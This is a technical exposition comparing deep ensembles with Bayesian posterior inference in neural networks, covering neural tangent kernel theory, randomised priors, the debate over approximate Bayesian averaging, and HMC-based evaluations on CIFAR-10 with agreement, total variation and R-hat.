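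A small change to the penalty repairs this. For each member, draw weights $w^0$ from the prior and a noise value $\varepsilon$ with the noise variance $\sigma^2$, then minimise

$$\frac{(f(x) - y - \varepsilon)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\lVert w - w^0 \rVert^2$$

The penalty now pulls each member towards its own random weights instead of towards zero, and each member fits a slightly different target. In the example with $\sigma^2 = 1/4$, the minimum is at $w_1 = 0.8(2 + \varepsilon) + 0.2a$ and $w_2 = b$. Across members, $w_1$ has mean 1.6 and variance $0.16 + 0.04 = 0.2$, exactly as in the posterior. Without the noise on the target, the variance would be 0.04.

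This method, called sample-then-optimise, works for any linear model with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) credits it to Papandreou and Yuille in 2010. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) shows that the result can be written in closed form as a prior draw plus a correction that makes it fit the noisy targets. Evaluating this formula directly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of observed outputs, so one might prefer to reach the same point by gradient descent.

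The guarantee does not hold for nonlinear models. *Randomize-Then-Optimize* (2014) applies the idea to nonlinear inverse problems, where one infers causes from indirect measurements. The optimised draws no longer follow the posterior, so the method computes their actual density and uses it to reweight the draws or reject some.

### Very wide networks

A neural network's output is not generally linear in its weights. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) showed that the output becomes a linear function of the changes in the weights during training as the width, the number of units in each hidden layer, grows without bound. This result holds for training on squared error with a small enough learning rate. The output becomes linear because each weight moves by a vanishing amount, but there are so many weights that together they can still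 fit the data.

Two functions of a pair of inputs, called kernels, describe this limit. The first is the covariance of the untrained network's outputs over random starts, where $f_0$ is the network before training:

$$K(x, x') = \mathbb{E}[f_0(x)\, f_0(x')]$$

The other is the neural tangent kernel, which multiplies the gradients of the output with respect to the weights:

$$\Theta(x, x') = \nabla_w f(x) \cdot \nabla_w f(x')$$

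If a small training step corrects the output at $x'$, the output at $x$ changes in proportion to $\Theta(x, x')$. In the wide limit $\Theta$ is the same for every random start and stays constant during training.

Let $X$ be the training inputs and $y$ their observed values, without noise. A fully trained network computes

$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + A(x)\,(y - f_0(X)), \qquad A(x) = \Theta(x, X)\,\Theta(X, X)^{-1}$$

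The bracket contains the untrained network's errors on the training data, and $A(x)$ determines how correcting those errors changes the output at $x$. An exact posterior draw under the prior $K$ has the same form, but with $B(x) = K(x, X)\,K(X, X)^{-1}$ in place of $A(x)$. Training therefore starts from functions drawn from the prior $K$, but corrects their errors by a different rule than exact posterior sampling does.

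Both results are Gaussian processes, so their means and covariances determine everything about them:

| Distribution over functions | Mean at $x$ | Covariance between $x$ and $x'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior under prior $K$ | $B(x)\,y$ | $K(x,x') - B(x)K(X,x')$ |
| Trained ensemble | $A(x)\,y$ | $K(x,x') - A(x)K(X,x') - K(x,X)A(x')^\top + A(x)K(X,X)A(x')^\top$ |
| Posterior under prior $\Theta$ | $A(x)\,y$ | $\Theta(x,x') - A(x)\Theta(X,x')$ |

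The ensemble has the same mean as the posterior under $\Theta$, but its covariance generally differs from that of either posterior. The three rows agree up to scale if $\Theta$ is a multiple of $K$. Lee and colleagues note that this is true for networks with no biases and no nonlinearity.

The kernels differ because of the layers before the last one. A network's output is a weighted sum of its last hidden units, and the random weights in that sum produce the covariance $K$. The gradients with respect to those weights contribute exactly $K$ to $\Theta$. The earlier layers' gradients add to $\Theta$ but not to $K$. If only the last layer is trained, $\Theta$ reduces to $K$, $A(x)$ becomes $B(x)$, and the ensemble samples the posterior exactly. This is sample-then-optimise again, but the hidden units do not change during training.

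The two-weight model can imitate all of this. Let $w_1$ represent the last layer, with a starting value $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. Let $w_2$ represent the earlier layers' change from their starting values, so it starts at zero. The observation is the value 2 at the input $(1, 1)$. Then $K(x,x') = x_1x_1'$ and $\Theta(x,x') = x_1x_1' + x_2x_2'$.

Under the prior $K$, $w_2$ is always zero, so the posterior has $w_1 = 2$ with certainty. Gradient descent changes both weights by equal amounts, so an ensemble member that starts at $(a, 0)$ ends at $(1 + a/2,\; 1 - a/2)$. At the input $(1, 0)$, the posterior predicts 2 with no uncertainty, while the ensemble's predictions have mean 1 and variance 1/4.

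### Adding the missing randomness

He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, proposed a correction. Training can change the earlier layers' contribution to the output, but at the start that contribution lacks the random component that the prior $\Theta$ requires. They supply it by adding a random function $\delta(x)$ to each member and never training it. In the two-weight model, $\delta(x) = b x_2$ with $b$ a standard normal. Training then has to fit $w_1 + w_2 + b = 2$, and the member's output at $(1, 0)$ becomes $1 + (a - b)/2$, with variance 1/2. These are the results at that input:

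| Procedure | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior under prior $K$ | 2 | 0 |
| Ensemble, only $w_1$ trained | 2 | 0 |
| Ensemble, both weights trained | 1 | 1/4 |
| Ensemble, both trained, with $\delta$ added | 1 | 1/2 |
| Posterior under prior $\Theta$ | 1 | 1/2 |

For a real network, one draws a second set of random weights, sets its last layer to zero, and takes its product with the gradient of the untrained network:

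$$\delta(x) = \nabla_w f_0(x) \cdot w^*$$

He et al. prove that, in the wide limit, $\delta$ is a Gaussian process with covariance $\Theta - K$, independent of $f_0$, so the sum $f_0 + \delta$ has covariance $\Theta$ before training. Adding $\delta$ does not change the gradients that drive training, so each trained sum is an exact draw from the posterior under $\Theta$. If the observations are noisy, one also adds noise to the targets and penalises movement away from the starting weights, as in sample-then-optimise.

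Osband and colleagues had already introduced randomised prior functions for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Each ensemble member is the sum of a fixed random network and a trainable one, and a penalty pulls the trainable weights towards zero. In a linear model, this is equivalent to pulling the total weights towards a draw from the prior, so the method gives exact posterior samples. It is not exact for a wide network with all its layers trained, because it lacks the function $\delta$, which corrects for the difference between $K$ and $\Theta$.

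A second theorem shows that, for noiseless data, the posterior under $\Theta$ is at least as uncertain as the standard ensemble, which is at least as uncertain as the posterior under $K$. This holds for the output at any input and for any weighted sum of outputs at several inputs. The variances 1/2, 1/4 and 0 in the table follow this order. Standard ensembles are too cautious by the standard of the prior $K$, so the theorem does not show that they are overconfident in general. He and colleagues say that one cannot generally tell when extra caution will help, because the model is always wrong in some respect. The measured gains from prior functions also depend on the task.

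The corrected ensemble exactly matches the posterior under the prior $\Theta$, which treats the network as a linear model with random weights on its gradients. Putting a Gaussian prior on the weights of the very wide network itself gives the prior $K$ instead, and the correction moves the ensemble's covariance away from the posterior covariance under $K$.

### Networks of finite width

Lee and colleagues trained 100 networks, each with three hidden layers of 8,192 units, on 128 examples. Along a line between two training inputs, the networks' mean and variance closely followed the ensemble formula. The posterior under $K$ was similar but visibly different, so either description might have satisfied someone who wanted only rough agreement at each input.

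Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2025), in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*, extended the theory to training that penalizes moving the weights away from their starting values. Earlier work had assumed, without proof, that wide networks stay nearly linear under this penalty. They proved that, with high probability, the distance between the network and its linear approximation is at most a constant times $(\log n)^c/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the width. Ignoring the logarithm, quadrupling the width halves the bound. The theorem gives no value for the constant, so it can't be used to calculate how wide a particular network must be for a given accuracy.

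The penalty affects the mean as observation noise does. The average of the trained networks over random initializations is the posterior mean under $\Theta$, but Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues confirm that the covariance is still not a posterior covariance. Making the networks wider therefore brings an ordinary ensemble closer to the ensemble formula but does not remove the difference between that formula and the posterior.

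The same mathematics explains random network distillation, a method that needs less computation. It trains one network to imitate a fixed, random one, and treats the remaining error at an input as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* that in the wide limit, half the expected squared error equals the variance of an ordinary ensemble. If the fixed target is built using the function $\delta$, the error becomes a draw from the posterior under $\Theta$, centred on zero. Adding an estimate of the posterior mean gives a full posterior sample. In tests with 10 training points and 5,000 test points, the gap between the squared errors and the ensemble variances shrank sharply as the networks grew wider.

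These theorems apply in the linear limit, where hidden units barely change their responses to inputs, whereas practical networks learn new features in their hidden layers. Zanger and colleagues call the relationship between distillation and ensembles at finite width, with feature learning, an open question. Classifiers also usually train on cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the correct label, and some of their outputs can keep growing during training. Lee and colleagues found that the linear approximation could then become much worse late in training. No theorem of this kind shows that an ensemble of ordinary image classifiers samples a posterior fixed in advance.

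### The dispute over approximate Bayesian averaging

Even without an exact result, one can argue that ensembles approximate a posterior well enough to count as Bayesian. Wilson and Izmailov (2021) give the fullest defence of this view in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*. They start from the goal of computing the averaged prediction, which is an integral over the weights. With a budget of 10 to 100 networks, one wants weights that come from regions with a lot of posterior probability and that give different functions. Exact posterior samples might waste some of that budget on near-duplicates. Separate training runs tend to end in different large basins, so the resulting networks are useful points for estimating the integral even though they weren't sampled from the posterior.

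This is a good argument about the averaged prediction, but it does not carry over to other uses of the members. Suppose the posterior makes $w_1$ and $w_2$ independent standard normals, and an ensemble has two members with weights $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. At each of the inputs $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the members' outputs have the correct mean, 0, and variance, 1. But each member gives the same output at both inputs, although the two outputs are independent under the posterior. The regression experiment that Wilson and Izmailov present as evidence compares distributions at single inputs, so it would not detect this error.

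They also point out that a deep ensemble, like the Bayesian posterior, converges to a single function once the data determine it. Some other methods of combining models keep a mixture however much data they receive, because the mixture itself is the hypothesis. The similarity between the ensemble and the posterior is real, but it is a weak test of the uncertainty that remains before the data determine the function. In the first example above, a second observation at $(0, 1)$ would fix $w_2$ and make all members identical, whether their starting standard deviation had been 1, 0.1 or 100.

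The harder problem is how often training ends in each basin, the region from which descent leads to a particular minimum. Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023) analysed gradient descent with very small steps on a loss with separate minima in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*. In their analysis, the probability that an ensemble member ends at a given minimum equals the probability that its random starting point lies in that minimum's basin. The formula does not include the amount of posterior probability around the minimum.

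A model with one weight shows the consequence. Let $f(x) = h(wx)$, where $h(z)$ is $z/3$ for positive $z$ and $-z$ for negative $z$, and suppose we observe the value 1 at $x = 1$ with very little noise. The weights $w = -1$ and $w = 3$ both fit perfectly. If the starting weight is uniform between $-10$ and 10, gradient descent takes negative starts to $-1$ and positive starts to 3, so half of the ensemble members end at each. With the same uniform distribution as the prior, the posterior puts a quarter of its probability near $-1$ and three quarters near 3. The output changes a third as fast with $w$ near 3 as it does near $-1$, so the range of weights that fit within the noise is three times as wide.

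At $x = -1$ the two fits predict 1/3 and 3. The ensemble's average is 1.67 and the posterior's is 2.33. Adding members would not close this gap, because it would only make the estimate of 1.67 more precise. Wilson and Izmailov justify equal weighting by arguing that separate solutions have similar losses and that the posterior has a similar shape around each of them. Here the losses are equal but the shapes differ, so equal weights are wrong. Whether the shapes are similar in large networks is an empirical question.

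D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, make the general objection that exploring many solutions "does not guarantee sampling from the right distribution". Their remedy is to train the members together and make them repel one another. At each step, member $i$ moves in the direction

$$\nabla \log p(w_i \mid \mathcal{D}) - \frac{\sum_j \nabla_{w_i} k(w_i, w_j)}{\sum_j k(w_i, w_j)}$$

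Here $k$ is large for members with similar weights and close to zero for distant ones. The left-hand term pulls the member towards more probable weights, and the right-hand term pushes it away from regions crowded with members. With infinitely many members and an exact estimate of their density, the two forces balance when the members are distributed according to the posterior.

Even with repulsion, an ensemble with few members can greatly understate the posterior's uncertainty. In the weight-decay example, the posterior variance of $w_2$ is 1, and ordinary training collapses all members to $w_2 = 0$. With two members and $k(w, w') = e^{-\lVert w - w' \rVert^2}$, the forces balance at $w_2 \approx \pm 0.52$, which gives a variance of about 0.27. Both members still have $w_1 = 1.6$, so the ensemble captures none of the posterior's uncertainty about that weight.

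Pushing the members' weights apart may still leave them computing the same function. D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore propose a repulsion based on the members' outputs on a batch of training inputs. This avoids counting networks with different weights but the same function as diverse, but it does not measure differences at inputs outside the batch.

Wild and colleagues obtain a similar guarantee by adding random noise to every training step, with or without repulsion. The members converge to the Bayesian posterior if training uses a prior, a log-likelihood loss and the right amount of noise, and runs long enough. They do not consider the plain method Bayesian "in any commonly accepted sense of the word". Yet when they compared plain, noisy and noisy-repulsive ensembles on eight regression datasets, no method consistently performed best.

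They explain this result using a loss with 2,000 minima and ensembles of 20 members. Each member settled in a minimum near its starting point, and 16 of the 20 were the only member in theirs. Noise moved members within their minima but not between them, and repulsion had little effect because most members were already in separate minima. The convergence guarantee applies to training times too long to be practical, so the methods ended up with almost the same members. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), which uses ensembles to forecast the El Niño climate cycle, summarises the literature similarly. It reports that plain ensembles do not converge to the posterior, and that the methods that do converge have not outperformed them.

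Wilson and Izmailov accept that adding members does not make an ensemble converge to the posterior. They reply that variational inference with Gaussians and the Laplace approximation, which fits a single Gaussian around one peak, do not converge to it either, yet everyone calls these methods Bayesian. This is a fair point about consistent naming. Every practical method for large networks is approximate, and it makes more sense to ask how close each one comes to the posterior than to sort them by name. But the reply shows only that the other methods also lack a guarantee, so one still has to measure how close an ensemble comes for each quantity one intends to use.

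### A prior chosen after training

Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, reach a bolder conclusion, that deep ensembles perform *exact* Bayesian averaging. In empirical Bayes one learns the prior from the data instead of fixing it beforehand. A common criterion is the marginal likelihood, the average probability of the data over weights drawn from the prior:

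$$p_\pi(\mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \pi}\,[p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)]$$

The marginal likelihood is the likelihood averaged over the prior, so it cannot exceed the maximum likelihood. If any prior is allowed, the one with the highest marginal likelihood puts all its probability on weights that fit the data as well as possible. These weights all have the same likelihood, so the posterior equals the prior. An ensemble whose members all reach the maximum likelihood, with equal probability on each, is such a prior and therefore its own posterior. Averaging its members' predictions is then exact Bayesian averaging.

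The proof is correct, but the ensemble members can have equal weights only if they fit the data equally well, and training may not match them closely enough. If two networks trained on 50,000 images differ by 0.001 in average log-likelihood per image, they differ by 50 over the whole dataset, so Bayes' rule would favour the better network by a factor of $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. If a classifier fits every label, its likelihood may have no maximum unless something limits the network's weights, because increasing them can keep raising the likelihood.

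Even with perfect training, the result does not single out a particular ensemble, because every distribution over the best-fitting weights is an optimal prior, whether it covers five very different networks, five copies of one network, or a single network. By this standard, ordinary training of one network also performs exact Bayesian averaging, with a posterior that has no epistemic uncertainty. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many priors are optimal, that their criterion does not determine which gives the best uncertainty estimates, and that one could object that such priors "trivialize" Bayesian inference. They see no contradiction with the work of Wild and colleagues, which fixes the prior in advance.

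The same reasoning applies to the very wide networks, whose trained ensembles are supposed to have no posterior interpretation. Each member fits the training data exactly, so all have the same likelihood, and using their distribution as the prior gives the same distribution as the posterior. The negative result therefore concerns priors that do not depend on the training data. In the two-weight imitation, every untrained member has $w_2 = 0$, while the trained members have $w_2 = 1 - a/2$. Bayes' rule only reweights functions that the prior allows, so no likelihood could turn the distribution of untrained members into that of the trained ones.

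If the prior can be chosen after training, calling an ensemble "Bayesian" doesn't constrain how much its members should differ at any input, or how their outputs should vary together. A prior fixed in advance determines both, as well as how the predictions must change when new data arrive. For example, the three members fitted earlier to the cubic curve predicted 150, 180 and 240 at $x = 6$, with a noise standard deviation of 3. Suppose we now observe the true height there, 216. With the three members as the prior, Bayes' rule puts practically all the probability on the member that predicts 240, because it is the closest, even though it misses the observation by eight standard deviations. Anyone who uses ensembles would instead retrain the networks and get curves that pass close to 216. To describe that as Bayesian, one would have to replace the prior with another learned from all 21 points.

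## Comparing the averaged prediction at each input

Given a good sample from a posterior, researchers can measure how far an ensemble is from that posterior. Most such measurements use the averaged prediction. In classification, this is a short list of probabilities for each input, so it is easy to compare across methods with different numbers of members. Researchers then reduce thousands of these lists to one or two numbers, and each way of doing so loses some information.

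### Agreement and total variation

Izmailov and colleagues used two metrics in their study of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). Let $\hat p$ be HMC's averaged prediction, $p$ the averaged prediction of another method, and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the test inputs. Agreement is the share of test inputs for which the two methods have the same most likely class:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I\bigl[\arg\max_j \hat p(y=j \mid x_i) = \arg\max_j p(y=j \mid x_i)\bigr]$$

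where $I$ is 1 if the equality holds and 0 if it does not. Total variation takes all the probabilities into account:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \bigl|\hat p(y=j \mid x_i) - p(y=j \mid x_i)\bigr|$$

At a single input, the total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two methods give to any group of classes. Over the whole test set, it is 0 if the two methods give identical predictions on every input, and 1 if they never give any probability to the same class on the same input.

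Suppose that two methods classify three photographs:

| Photograph | Method A (cat, dog, bird) | Method B (cat, dog, bird) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.02, 0.96, 0.02 | 0.30, 0.50, 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.50 |

Both methods predict cat, dog and bird for the three photographs, so agreement is 100%, but the average total variation is $(0.56 + 0.46 + 0.50)/3 \approx 0.51$. Method A gives a 4% chance that the first photograph shows something other than a cat, and method B gives 60%. Someone who sends a photograph to a human whenever the predicted chance of error exceeds 20% would send none of the three under method A and all of them under method B.

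Agreement can also be low when total variation is small. If one method gives cat 51% and dog 49% on every photograph, and another gives cat 49% and dog 51%, agreement is zero but total variation is only 0.02. In general, the top class can differ at an input only if the total variation there is at least half the gap between the first method's two highest probabilities. Low agreement can therefore mean that the top two probabilities are close at many inputs, so it helps to report both metrics.

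Both are averages over inputs, so neither shows which inputs the predictions differ on. A total variation of 0.115 could mean a difference of 0.115 on every image, or completely opposed predictions on 11.5% of images and identical ones on the rest.

### Entropy and calibration

Methods are also commonly compared using entropy histograms and calibration curves. A histogram of the averaged predictions' entropies over the test set shows how often a method is confident, since a confident prediction has low entropy. A calibration curve groups inputs by confidence, the probability of the top class, and plots each group's accuracy. A well-calibrated method is right on 80% of the inputs where its confidence is 80%, and likewise at every other level. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size.

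Entropy doesn't depend on which class has the probability, so a prediction of 90% cat and 10% dog has the same entropy as the reverse. The histogram also doesn't show which image has which entropy. Calibration depends only on the confidence for each input and whether the top class was right.

Matching entropies and calibration curves are necessary for matching predictions, but far from sufficient. For example, two methods might each classify 100 photographs of cats and dogs, always giving 90% probability to the chosen class. Each misclassifies ten photographs, with no overlap between the two sets. The methods then have the same accuracy, histogram of entropies, calibration curve and average log-likelihood. But they choose opposite classes on 20 photographs, so their agreement is 80% and the average total variation distance between their predictions is $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$.

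### Fifty networks against three HMC chains

Izmailov and colleagues trained a 20-layer image classifier, ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10. They changed the usual setup so that the posterior would be well defined and HMC could sample from it. They left out data augmentation (random changes to the training images) because it makes the likelihood random. They replaced batch normalisation because it makes the output for one training image depend on the others in its batch. They also chose a smooth activation function so that HMC would accept more of its proposals. Each weight had a Gaussian prior with variance 1/5. All methods used the same 40,960 training images, which divide evenly among 512 chips.

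Izmailov and colleagues ran three HMC chains, each a continuous run from its own random start. Each sample took 70,248 small steps, with a gradient over the whole training set at every step. They discarded the first 50 samples of each chain and kept the next 240, for a total of 720. They compared these samples with an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks, mean-field variational inference (which fits an independent Gaussian to each weight), and four stochastic-gradient samplers. The simplest sampler, SGLD, adds noise to ordinary training steps, and SGHMC also adds momentum. The other two are variants of SGHMC whose step size rises and falls in cycles, and one of them also uses a separate scale for each weight.

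The test sets were the standard 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and CIFAR-10-C, which contains the same images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise or blur, at five intensities. The CIFAR-10-C figures are averages over all 80 combinations of corruption and intensity.

| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement, corrupted | Total variation, corrupted |
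|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain against the other two | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| Single trained network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% | 72.0% | 0.334 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% | 79.3% | 0.220 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% | 75.5% | 0.245 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% | 78.0% | 0.214 |
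| SGHMC | 89.4% | 92.0% | 0.109 | 78.2% | 79.0% | 0.203 |
| SGHMC, cyclical | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% | 80.9% | 0.194 |
| SGHMC, cyclical, scaled | 87.5% | 91.0% | 0.111 | 73.4% | 79.7% | 0.205 |

The top row shows how closely one HMC chain agrees with the other two, which is a more reasonable standard than 100% agreement. The ensemble's 91.5% looks quite close to the chains' 94.0%. The ensemble compares less well on total variation, where its 0.115 is more than one and a half times the 0.074 between chains.

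Averaging 50 networks removes much of a single network's distance from HMC, and the ensemble is closer to HMC than mean-field variational inference is on every measure in the table. This supports Wilson and Izmailov's view that ensembles approximate Bayesian averaging at least as well as some methods commonly called Bayesian. The comparison with the samplers SGLD and SGHMC is mixed. Izmailov and colleagues write that ensembles beat both in total variation on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but by their own figures the ensemble is slightly further from HMC, at 0.115 against 0.110 and 0.109. The ensemble does beat both in agreement on corrupted images. Izmailov and colleagues also give a more cautious summary, that ensembles are about as close to HMC as SGLD is, which fits these results.

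Some of these gaps are too small to interpret. With 10,000 test images, an agreement of 91.5% has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points from the random choice of images alone. Averaging a limited number of members also adds error. At an image where half the posterior's members are sure of one class and half of another, the average of 50 exact posterior draws would typically miss the true probability of 0.5 by about 0.056. Some of the ensemble's 0.115 may therefore come from its size rather than from how its members were trained.

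The methods rank differently when their entropy histograms and calibration curves are compared with HMC's. The ensemble and variational inference were more confident than HMC, while SGLD was slightly less confident and the scaled cyclical sampler slightly more. SGLD and the scaled sampler matched HMC's histogram and curve better than the ensemble did, but the scaled sampler chose HMC's top class on slightly fewer ordinary images than the ensemble, 91.0% against 91.5%. HMC's confidence was lower than its accuracy, so the ensemble's calibration curve was further from HMC's because the ensemble was among the best-calibrated methods.

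An ensemble's distance from HMC also depends on its training recipe. Balabanov, Mehlig and Linander (2022), in *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles*, trained new ensembles with the same architecture and compared them with the HMC samples that Izmailov's group had released. They used a variational formula to set the weight decay and did not stop training early. Their plain ensemble of 50 networks reached 92.5% agreement and a total variation of 0.100, about level with the best sampler in the earlier study. The new recipe changed the ensemble's total variation by 0.015, more than the 0.012 difference between the best and worst of the four samplers.

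### Whether the chains had converged

All these distances are measured from 720 HMC samples, which approximate a posterior that nobody can compute exactly. HMC converges to the posterior in the long run, but a finite chain may have explored only part of it. The usual check is a statistic called $\hat R$ ("R-hat"), which compares chains with different starting points.

One picks a single number that each sampled network determines, such as one of its weights or its probability of "cat" for one photograph. Let $W$ be the average variance of this number within a chain, and $V$ the variance of the chain averages. For $M$ chains of $N$ samples each,

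$$\hat R = \frac{M+1}{M}\cdot\frac{\frac{N-1}{N}W + V}{W} - \frac{N-1}{MN} \;\approx\; 1 + \frac{M+1}{M}\cdot\frac{V}{W}$$

where the approximation holds for long chains. If every chain has explored the same distribution, the chain averages nearly coincide and $\hat R$ is close to 1. If each chain is stuck in its own region, $V$ is large compared with $W$ and so is $\hat R$. A common threshold is 1.1.

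Izmailov and colleagues calculated $\hat R$ for every weight and for every class probability on the test set. Most weights had small values, but some had very large ones, so the chains were sampling from different distributions over weights. The chains can still explore the same functions, for example if they start with their hidden units in different orders and never swap them. The $\hat R$ values for class probabilities were much better, with about 91% below 1.1 on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB, a collection of film reviews. Izmailov and colleagues concluded that HMC mixes well in the space of predictions, though not in the space of weights.

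A value below 1.1 does not guarantee that the chain averages are close, because $\hat R$ measures the difference between chains relative to the variation within them. Suppose three chains give a photograph average cat probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, so that $V = 0.01$. If the probabilities within each chain have a standard deviation of 0.1, then $\hat R$ is 2.33 and the check fails. If the standard deviation is 0.4, then $\hat R$ is 1.08 and the check passes, although the chain averages still differ by up to 20 percentage points. Variation this wide does occur on some CIFAR-10 images, where the samples from one chain moved between a probability near 1 for the correct class and a probability near 0.

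Chains can also pass at every input separately but disagree on how predictions at different inputs vary together. Suppose that in one chain, half the members give "cat" a probability of 0.9 on each of two photographs and half give it 0.1 on each. In a second chain, half give 0.9 on the first photograph and 0.1 on the second, and half do the reverse. On each photograph both chains have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so $\hat R$ is 1. But the probability that *both* photographs show cats is $(0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41$ in the first chain and 0.09 in the second. For this joint probability, $\hat R$ is about 1.96.

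$\hat R$ can detect the problem only if it is calculated for quantities that involve several inputs, and the published values are for weights and single-input probabilities. No version of $\hat R$ can reveal a region of the posterior that every chain has missed, and Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that such regions may always remain.

*Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022) poses a more direct challenge. It re-examined the released samples and counted the images on which all three chains have the same top class. The chains agreed on 90% of the ordinary test images but on fewer than 60% of the images with certain corruptions. These figures are not exactly comparable with those above, because requiring all three chains to agree is stricter than comparing one chain with the other two combined.

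To test whether this was noise from having 240 samples per chain, Sharma and colleagues built artificial chains by resampling the first chain with replacement. The artificial chains agreed on more than 94% of images in every dataset. The team concluded that each real chain had explored only part of the posterior, and that further chains would probably reach new parts. Resampling probably understates the noise, because it treats the draws as independent when successive HMC samples are correlated. But the correlation would have to be very strong to explain the whole gap between 94% and 60%.

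If the HMC average is a total variation distance $d$ from the exact posterior's average, then the ensemble's distance from the exact average lies between $0.115 - d$ and $0.115 + d$, and the cyclical sampler's lies between $0.099 - d$ and $0.099 + d$. These ranges guarantee that the sampler is closer only if $d$ is below 0.008. The value of $d$ is unknown, but the distance of 0.074 between one chain and the other two means that at least one side of that comparison is 0.037 or more from the exact average. The actual errors may be less damaging to the ranking than this worst case, and pooling all three chains should reduce them. Still, the table supports the conclusion that a single network is much further away than an ensemble far more strongly than it supports any ranking of the ensemble among the samplers.

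Despite this, the samples remain the best available reference for a network of this size. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) still call the study a gold standard.

### How the choice of test inputs changes the result

Agreement and total variation depend on the test inputs as well as the two methods being compared. The same 50 networks have a total variation from HMC of 0.115 on ordinary test images and 0.220 on corrupted ones. A test set with equal numbers of each would give about 0.17, and other proportions could give any value between 0.115 and 0.220.

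Balabanov and colleagues show the effect in toy experiments, where the reference is much easier to compute. They used two classes of points on a plane, a network with two hidden layers of ten units, and 8,000 HMC samples from four chains. They compared 1,024 plain networks with these samples, first on test points spread evenly over a square of side 2 around the training region, then on points spread over a square of side 20. The smaller square has 1% of the larger one's area.

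| Training set | Agreement, small square | Agreement, large square | Total variation, small square | Total variation, large square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes least mixed | 98.3% | 95.2% | 0.028 | 0.075 |
| Intermediate | 98.9% | 95.4% | 0.016 | 0.054 |
| Classes most mixed | 99.1% | 96.8% | 0.012 | 0.044 |

Total variation roughly triples when the test points are spread more widely, although neither the ensemble nor the posterior has changed. Agreement falls by only a few percentage points, so it shows the mismatch much less clearly. The choice of test points can also hide a difference between methods. On the most mixed training set, Balabanov and colleagues tested a variant of their ensemble in which pairs of networks exchange weights at random. On the small square, it matched HMC as closely as the plain ensemble did. On the large square, it was closer to HMC, with a total variation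 of 0.039 compared with 0.044 for the plain ensemble.

Comparisons across classification problems need similar care. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the plain ensemble agreed with HMC on 71.4% of ordinary images and 53.3% of corrupted ones. With more classes, the methods have more ways to differ. The CIFAR-100 reference also uses 120 HMC samples instead of 720, so more of the difference may be noise in the reference.

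### Closer to the posterior or better at predicting

Agreement and total variation measure how close predictions are to the posterior's averaged prediction (fidelity), while accuracy and log-likelihood measure how well they match the true labels (performance). Fidelity can improve while performance worsens, or the reverse, because the posterior is correct only relative to a prior and a likelihood, which may suit the test data badly.

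On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, accuracy and agreement with HMC moved in opposite directions. HMC was right 70.9% of the time and the ensemble 77.0%, so making the ensemble predict more like HMC would have made it less accurate. SGLD had the highest accuracy, 78.8%, but agreed with HMC less often than the ensemble did. Even a single trained network was slightly more accurate than HMC.

Izmailov and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the individual members. Ordinary training searches for weights that fit the training data as well as possible, whereas HMC samples typically fit it less well. Averaging many samples more than makes up for this on clean images, but not on corrupted ones. They tested this explanation on handwritten digits with added noise. At one high noise level, an ordinarily trained network classified nearly 60% of the digits correctly, while a single HMC sample classified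 only about 20% correctly. The gap closed when they sampled from a "cold" posterior, which concentrates on the best-fitting weights. They suggest that doing well on corrupted images may be a sign that an approximate Bayesian method approximates the posterior poorly.

The dropout ensembles of Balabanov and colleagues fit this pattern. Each combines 50 networks trained with dropout, and each network makes one random pass at prediction time. On ordinary images they reached 94.1% agreement with HMC and a total variation of 0.080, much closer than the plain ensemble. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images they were again closer, with a total variation of 0.164 against 0.206, but less accurate, at 76.3% against 78.5%. Balabanov and colleagues tuned the dropout rate to match HMC, so these results show how close such an ensemble can come when a reference is available to tune it, which is rare in practice.

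Higher fidelity does not always reduce performance. HMC was more accurate than the plain ensemble on ordinary images, and its confidence separated CIFAR-10 images from unfamiliar ones slightly better. With HMC, a CIFAR-10 image had an 88% chance of receiving higher confidence than a photograph of a house number, compared with 85% for the ensemble.

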